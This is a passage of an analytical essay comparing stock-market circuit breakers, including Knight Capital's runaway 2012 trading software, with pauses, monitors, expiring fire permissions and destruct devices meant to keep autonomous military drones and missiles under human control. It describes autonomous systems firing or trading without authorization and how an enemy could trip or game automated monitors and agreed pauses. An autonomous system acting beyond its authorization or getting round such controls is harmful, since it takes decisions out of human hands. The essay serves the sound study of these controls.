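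Uncertainty about which trades an exchange will cancel can drive away the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose a trader buys that $40 share at $15 and resells it at $30 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he has sold a share he doesn't own and must buy another at $40, so he loses $10. A trader who fears this may not buy until the panic is over.

The SEC therefore approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades in September 2010. The exchanges later planned to let every trade inside a share's price band stand (Markets Media, *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp*), and in 2022 they adopted a version with a few exceptions. Someone who buys inside the band can now be fairly sure that the trade will stand.

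### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, began trading on a huge scale without anyone at the firm deciding to. This is the closest market parallel to a government discovering that its own weapon is acting without orders.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of a customer's order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code for its order router and reused the old Power Peg switch to activate it. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

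When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old code. It no longer had a count that would make it stop, so it kept sending orders. Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second.

The first signs came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff the first of 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts and quickly realized that something was wrong.

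Knight's staff then had trouble identifying the problem. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these particular positions came from. The monitoring screen lagged under the volume of trades and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

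Knight had no procedures for halting the router or guiding staff in an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This left the old code on all eight servers, and those seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The trading continued for about 45 minutes and lost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

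An automatic limit could have prevented most of this. Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

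The exchanges' circuit breakers could do little about Knight's program. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said that the breakers for individual stocks and the clearer cancellation rules had helped to limit the damage, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). But those breakers reacted only to prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. In most of the others, its program could buy and sell enormous quantities without moving the price far enough to trigger a halt.

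People readily believed that Knight's trades were a mistake, since no firm would lose $460 million on purpose, but Knight still could not take them back. The New York Stock Exchange examined about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, including Wizzard Software, which had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76, according to MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012). Schapiro defended letting the other trades stand because she saw no good reason to spread the cost of one firm's technology mistakes across the market, Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported. Other firms had to rescue Knight, and it later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule on checking orders, the SEC (2013) announced.

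Knight owned the servers, which still responded to commands, and nobody was jamming the connection or shooting at the engineers. A government with a stray drone might lack these advantages, so 45 minutes is closer to a good result than a bad one for an unprepared organization. Knight might have needed only one second if it had prepared.

### 1,278 halts in a day

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the American market opened in disorder. That day, 21 of the 41 largest companies by market value (51%) fell by 10% or more at some point, compared with 30% of over 4,000 smaller companies, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*.

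The price bands set off 1,278 pauses in individual securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of these affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, although 80% of all such products had none.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of those shares weren't trading, so the firms couldn't tell what a fund was worth and stopped buying it. Its price fell until trading in the fund paused too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every share listed on Nasdaq had opened on time.

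Each rule worked as written. The S&P 500 was down only about 5% at its lowest, so there was no market-wide halt, and hundreds of securities stopped and restarted separately while everything else kept trading. Some investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell by 15% sold at a loss of 30% because there were no buyers in between. The exchanges responded with plans for fewer pauses and a standard, automated way to reopen trading.

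Regulators already had signs that the price bands did less than intended. SEC staff studied the plan's early period and found that a large share of the pauses came at the start of the day. They found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

### March 2020

The 7% market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The previous market-wide halt was in 1997, under an older version of the rule.

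| Date | Halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 15 minutes | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 15 minutes | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 15 minutes | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 15 minutes | −5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the second threshold of 13%. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which it had halted. A halt gives investors 15 minutes to think, but it can't reverse a fall they still agree with afterwards. On these days, many concluded that shares were worth less because much of the economy was about to shut down.

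It is hard to say whether the halts helped, because nobody can rerun the same days without them. MIT Sloan reported that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during what he called a major fundamental shock.

### Selling before the doors close

Chen worried that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

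An investor with $100 of his own and $100 of borrowed money owns $200 of shares. While the market is open, he can sell some as the price falls and pay down his debt. During a halt he can't sell, and if the shares reopen at half their price, he has lost his own $100. He therefore has a reason to sell when the price gets close to the threshold for a halt, even if he thinks the shares are cheap.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model of a market whose investors disagree about what shares are worth, and compares that market with and without a breaker. Optimists normally borrow to buy more shares, which supports the price. As a halt approaches, they have to cut their borrowing in case they are left unable to trade, so the price comes to reflect the pessimists' views. Trading surges near the threshold and the price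 swings more violently, which makes a halt more likely. A 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues had already found that having a breaker raises the chance of reaching its trigger.

In the model, investors as a group can gain or lose from a circuit breaker, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). The result depends on how much of their trading shares risk, which a halt prevents, and how much is irrational speculation, which may be better stopped.

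Tests on real markets give the idea some support. Chen and his co-authors found the predicted pattern. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a market collapse in which individual stocks also had daily price limits. By one measure, the pull of a stock's upper limit was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the threshold for a general halt. Only a small group of stocks reached their upper limits in that collapse, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

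At the start of 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell through both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, when the market shut less than half an hour after opening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear that the market would close before they could sell. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% are three times as far apart.

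Part of the fall would have happened anyway, since Chinese investors had other worries that week. But the rule gave them a reason to sell early, which the CME's five-second pause in 2010 could hardly have done. A trader loses little by being unable to sell for five seconds, and he could not easily predict the pause, because it depended on the orders waiting at that instant. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, builds on a similar idea by proposing to halt trade when prices become too volatile rather than when they reach a published level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. China's regulators instead suspended their breaker from 8 January, after four days of trading.

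## Whether armed forces could build a comparable pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer could stop trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds in 2010 because every buyer and seller traded through it. Two navies at a disputed sea border have no shared system that could pause them both. But each government controls its own weapons and can make them pause without its rival's agreement.

### Five things a market pause relies on

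| Condition | Between hostile states | Within one state's forces |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with authority over all sides | No | Yes, while its orders get through |
| A shared measure that sets off the halt | Only if they agree on one and count alike | Yes, apart from what jamming hides |
| A halt that binds everyone at once | No | Nearly, for the systems that the order reaches |
| Little loss from waiting | Seldom in a crisis | Depends on what the enemy does meanwhile |
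| Power to cancel what happened | No | Only for weapons still on their way |

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, an American army officer, and his co-authors Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton admit that combat has no equivalent of a stock exchange. They suggest a treaty could instead require a circuit breaker inside every military AI system. Each breaker would calculate an "escalation metric" from factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, all sides' autonomous weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

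Traders all get a share price from the same feed, but each army would have to calculate the escalation metric from its own sensor data. Suppose a circuit breaker is set to stop both armies' drones at 20 engagements in a minute. If 22 occur but jamming hides three of them from army A, army B's drones will count 22 and stop firing, while army A's will count 19 and keep firing on B's.

Such a treaty would also be hard to police. Brown and his co-authors cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can measure a stock of nerve agent, but an army could change its software an hour after inspectors left.

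Pausing is more dangerous for a navy than for a trader, who loses little by waiting five seconds, because an admiral who waits five minutes may lose the fleet. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart argues that in missile warfare at sea the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, and that a smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes if its first salvo is a surprise.

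In one respect armed forces are better placed than markets, because one side's pause can slow an exchange of fire by itself. A drone fleet that stops firing removes a source of fire, whereas the trading firms that switched off their programs in 2010 made the fall in prices worse. In the flash-war model, A's restraint brought the combined reply ratio below one. The side that pauses does, however, put itself at a disadvantage. A government's pause would be less like a stock exchange's trading halt than like the $2 million limit that Knight Capital set for its own account but never connected to any automated control.

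### Limits a government can set on its own weapons

A weapon's permission to attack can be set to expire unless somebody renews it. The idea is older than computers. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines allowed unanchored mines only if they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them.

In a modern version, the control station might send each drone a coded renewal of its permission to fire every 20 minutes. A drone that missed one could still fly and watch, but not fire. This would shorten the time needed to stop the drones. In the earlier example, a recall order failed to reach two of 40 drones on average, but here those two would stop firing within 20 minutes anyway. Unauthorized fire would also be easier to identify, because any shot after the permission expired would plainly count.

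An enemy could jam the renewals for 20 minutes and then attack drones that can't shoot back. Longer permissions resist jamming better, but they leave a faulty drone dangerous for longer. Shugart expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in a war, and he doubts that limits on lethal autonomy would survive large-scale combat. A government could keep permissions short in peacetime and let its leaders lengthen them if war seemed likely, but that would loosen control when a stray shot would be most likely to look deliberate.

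The Pentagon's directive already limits the time and area of autonomous attacks. Capping their number as well would reduce the damage from faults that these limits miss, such as a wrong entry on the target list. Less damage tends to give leaders more time to detect and disavow an unauthorized attack.

Each drone is easy to limit because its software can count its own shots. But 100 drones with one shot each can still make 100 attacks. To hold the whole fleet to ten, the drones would have to share their shot counts over links that an enemy might jam. A commander could avoid this by letting only ten drones fire and using the other 90 to watch, but would then have too little firepower ready if 30 boats attacked. An enemy could also send ten cheap decoys to use up the drones' shots, then send the real boats. Limits on where the drones can operate have a similar weakness, because an enemy can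 watch where they turn back and stay out of their reach.

A monitoring program could also stop a drone's attacks when something looks wrong, such as two navigation systems disagreeing or the drone firing more often than it ever had in exercises. The Pentagon's principles for AI, reprinted in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". They don't specify whether a person or a program should do this, or how fast.

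An automatic pause shortens the time needed both to notice an unauthorized action and to stop it, because the halt itself alerts the duty officer. The pause should come before any report, since staff may ignore a report, as Knight Capital's staff did.

The main drawback is false alarms. If the monitor trips wrongly once in 1,000 flying hours and 40 drones fly around the clock, there will be nearly one false alarm a day. A navy can tolerate losing one drone for an hour. If it halts all 40 each time, in case they share the fault, it will disarm its whole patrol on about three days in five. It could halt the fleet only when a second drone trips soon after the first, but a real fault would then have more time to cause harm.

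An enemy who knows what trips the monitor can trip it on purpose, for instance with false navigation signals. An enemy may be able to discover these triggers by experiment. Shugart notes that an adversary might provoke an uncrewed system to learn how its makers programmed it to react.

### Destroying a missile after launch

Missiles used in tests carry a device that lets a safety officer blow them up if they fly off course. Nuclear missiles on duty carry no such device, and the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding one in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). A control centre would learn of a launch from radar, satellites or sensors at the silo. If nobody had authorized the launch, the centre would send the missile a coded destruct signal by satellite and give the target country the missile's position and path. Only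 people with the authority to launch could order the destruction.

Frankel found that, despite the 1971 agreement, the United States had deployed nothing that could destroy a stray nuclear missile in flight, and he found no sign of an official study. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) reports that this was still true 34 years after Frankel wrote. It cites General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, who objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would give an enemy a way to disable American missiles.

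Frankel answered that the code would be a random number and the missile would accept only a few attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million. A spy is a more serious threat, so Frankel proposed storing the codes in separate places and splitting some of them between centres. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct device once a president had irrevocably decided on a real attack.

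The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead silently, but the target country would still see the missile coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted visible destruction, which would stop the weapon and also help the launching government be believed. He worried that a government could fake a conventional explosion, so he considered a very small nuclear one, high above the earth, whose X-rays the other side's satellites could detect. That would be strong evidence, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and a frightened government might mistake the flash for an attack on its satellites.

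The main costs are satellites and redesigned warheads. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the added complexity and risk of failure. If forced to choose, though, they somewhat preferred the device to locks that could prevent them from launching.

The device could also tempt leaders to launch earlier. Frankel calculated that a president who fired on warning of an attack would gain about 20 minutes to check whether the warning was right. He thought this would make the threat to launch on warning more credible, and he considered it unrealistic that a president would use the device to play chicken. But only the president who fired would gain this time, because the other side would see missiles coming and couldn't know that he might still destroy them.

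Flight time limits what the destruct device can do. According to Allen and Levin, an American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals for part of the last minute. In the earlier missile-strike example, A needed one minute to notice the launch and five to identify it as unauthorized. By then, a missile with a range of 500 kilometres had landed. A destruct device would have helped only if the launcher had immediately reported that it had fired without a valid order.

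### A thirty-minute wait before a wider reply

The injured state can add far more time than any of these devices can save. It can let its weapons defend themselves at once, but require a person to approve any wider reply.

In the drone clash, A needed 56 minutes to disavow its drone's shot. Suppose B's drones return fire and the shooting stops after a few rounds. B's standing orders also send a rocket battery to bombard the airfield that A's drone came from. The crew need 30 minutes to drive into position and aim, so they fire 26 minutes before A can disavow the shot. If B's orders add a 30-minute wait, the battery can't fire until 60 minutes after the first shot. A's disavowal is complete four minutes before then, and B's commander cancels the bombardment.

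The wait has to start when the battery is ready. If it ran while the crew were still driving, the two half-hours would overlap and A would gain no time. If A took twice as long as assumed, it would need 112 minutes, and a battery that fired automatically when the wait ended, after 60 minutes, would fire 52 minutes too early. If the battery can't fire without a commander's approval, B's leaders can go on waiting, as Kennedy did in 1962.

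Now suppose A ordered the attack as the start of an offensive. It has 24 strike aircraft at the airfield and begins launching them 30 minutes after the first shot, one every two minutes. B's rockets would have caught nearly all of them on the ground if B had not waited, but by the end of the wait 15 have left, and some may be on their way to B's own airfields. The battery has also spent half an hour in the open, where A's drones can find it. B has lost its best chance to weaken the offensive, and people may die because it waited.

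Whether B should take that risk depends on how likely an accident is. Let p be the probability that the attack was an accident, H the harm B avoids by waiting if it was, and D the extra damage B suffers by waiting if it wasn't. Waiting is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p > D ÷ (D + H).

If H is ten times D, B should wait whenever the chance of an accident is above 9%. If disavowals work only half the time, H counts half as much and the threshold rises to 17%. If waiting could harm B as much as a needless war would, the threshold is 50%, and few governments would put the chance of an accident that high after an attack by a rival. Shugart's point about first salvos matters so much because D can be enormous at sea.

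B can reduce D by protecting its forces and people during the wait, much as traders could still withdraw their orders during the CME's pause. Without firing at A, B can move its aircraft to other airfields, send its ships out of harbour, get people into shelters and ready its interceptors. It would also help to announce that the wait exists but keep its length secret, because an enemy who knew it lasted 30 minutes could plan to finish the first stage of an offensive in that time.

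An enemy could also exploit a loose definition of self-defence by provoking one of B's drones into destroying something valuable, then treating that as an attack by B. B could allow its drones to fire in self-defence only at incoming weapons and the drone or vessel that fired them. Strikes on anything farther back, such as the airfield or a command post, would need a person's approval.

### Rules for two sides

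Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near those of other countries. The governments involved could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz was still suggesting such an agreement in 2026.

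One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired at them. If every country adopted it, no system that worked properly would start a fight.

Under a rule that drones may fire only when fired upon, a faulty drone could still start an exchange of fire. If one of A's drones fires by mistake, B's drone may fire back, and A's other drones may then fire on B's. Every shot after the first obeys the rule, so the rule doesn't lower the reply ratio, which is the number of shots fired in reply to each shot. The two sides could lower it by agreeing that a drone under fire must retreat or may fire back only once.

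The rule is also hard for small drones to follow because they usually won't survive the first hit, while a large ship may. Horowitz and Scharre recall that in the First World War, the old rules for capturing merchant ships required submarines to surface, where they were easy to attack, and governments ended up abandoning the rules.

According to CNAS's 2021 report, rules about outward behaviour have an advantage because a foreign navy can watch what a drone does without reading its code. CNAS's 2024 report makes the same point about position, movement and markings. But Shugart thinks a rival can't readily verify whether a drone will answer an attack with deadly force, or whether a person is controlling it. A rival therefore can't really test a promise not to shoot first until someone shoots, and B's 30-minute wait would be just as hard to check.

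An agreed pause could be a withdrawal, since radar can verify distances. Two governments might agree that after any shot between uncrewed systems, both will pull these systems back ten kilometres for an hour. Each could see the other's larger drones leave, and any that stayed behind would need several minutes to reach a target. Horowitz and Scharre similarly propose areas that are permanently closed to autonomous systems. They expect this to be difficult in disputed waters, where a government may fear that withdrawing will weaken its claim.

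Earlier agreements of this kind have had some success. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions between American and Soviet ships, but Soviet warships still rammed American ones in the 1980s. Even when a rule fails to prevent a clash, it can keep the clash small enough for leaders to deal with. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, and their soldiers still killed each other there in 2020. Shugart thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

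### A message that a drone is out of control

Ships that lose control and can't manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep clear. Shugart recommends creating ways to indicate that an uncrewed system is out of control.

A military version could be a short digital message that a drone or its control station sends automatically, giving the drone's identity and position. A cryptographic signature would let the neighbour check that the message came from the other government's equipment and that nobody had altered it. Both governments would agree on the wording beforehand, so no official would need to decide what to admit. In the drone clash, identifying, deciding and sending took 40 of A's 56 minutes, and the message could cut them to a few seconds, less than the two minutes A spent stopping the drone alongside those steps. A would then need 18 minutes in total: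 one to notice, two to stop the drone and 15 to be believed.

A signed message declaring a drone out of control works only if something detects the fault. When a drone has misidentified a patrol boat as a gunboat, the drone and its control station may both register nothing unusual. The signature also can't prove that the message is true, since a government could declare a drone out of control and then use it to attack.

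The message would be more convincing if it also gave the neighbour permission to shoot the drone down. An honest government could no longer use the drone anyway, but one that was lying would risk losing a drone it needed. A warning before the attack is better still, because the neighbour can then move its boats. But the message reveals the drone's location, and an enemy who stole the signing key could send false alarms about working drones.

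### Setting off a pause, or beating it

An hour's pause can favor one side, which could then trigger it on purpose. Suppose A has just landed troops on a disputed island and B's drones are on their way to attack. If A fires one shot at a B drone and calls it a malfunction, the agreed withdrawal begins. B's drones turn back, and A's troops have an hour to dig in. A losing commander might do the same to give reinforcements time to arrive.

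The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper warns of the opposite tactic, in which an aggressor advances slowly enough to avoid tripping the breaker. It calls for the escalation metric to catch subtler aggression and would let defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that keeping a skirmish from becoming a war might mean that defenders lose some battles. A small country that might lose its only port in such a battle is unlikely to sign such an agreement.

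An aggressor can also strike before the pause begins. Investors may sell early when they expect a trading halt, and a commander has a stronger reason to hurry. If a circuit breaker trips at 20 engagements in a minute, the aggressor can order 100 drones to fire in the same second, and the breaker then stops the other side from responding. The danger returns as the pause is about to end, because each side wants to fire first.

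American nuclear planners have raised a similar objection to keeping fewer missiles ready to launch. The Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy quoted in NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, concluded that doing so could give an adversary an incentive to attack before "re-alerting" was complete. The objection applies to any pause that leaves forces unable to respond for a known period. It is weaker if the forces can still defend themselves, or if enough would survive to respond later.

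Shugart would let either side suspend most of his proposed measures at any time. Governments would probably insist on this, but a notice of suspension during a crisis would look like the last step before an attack. He expects the measures to be of limited use in a full-blown crisis and more useful in calmer times, when they might prevent one.

### What governments have agreed so far

The review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries that opposed the push for binding rules.

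The day before, Scott Bessent gave CNBC more than one version of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using Trump's term for AI. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

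If the rule covers any military decision, it forbids the US Navy's automatic Phalanx guns, which Washington probably did not intend. If it covers only major operations, drones could still return fire by themselves, but a person would have to approve the bombing of an airfield. That would be close to B's rule in the example, but without the 30-minute wait.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments must still decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how it would monitor the other. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. It is also unclear whether an automatic reply counts as launching an operation.

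Xi called more broadly for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that both governments' accounts of his November 2024 meeting with President Joe Biden were more specific, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's account includes no minimum time for the person to decide. If an officer approved a computer's list of targets two seconds after it appeared, a person would have been involved, but the government would have gained only two seconds to disavow the first shot.
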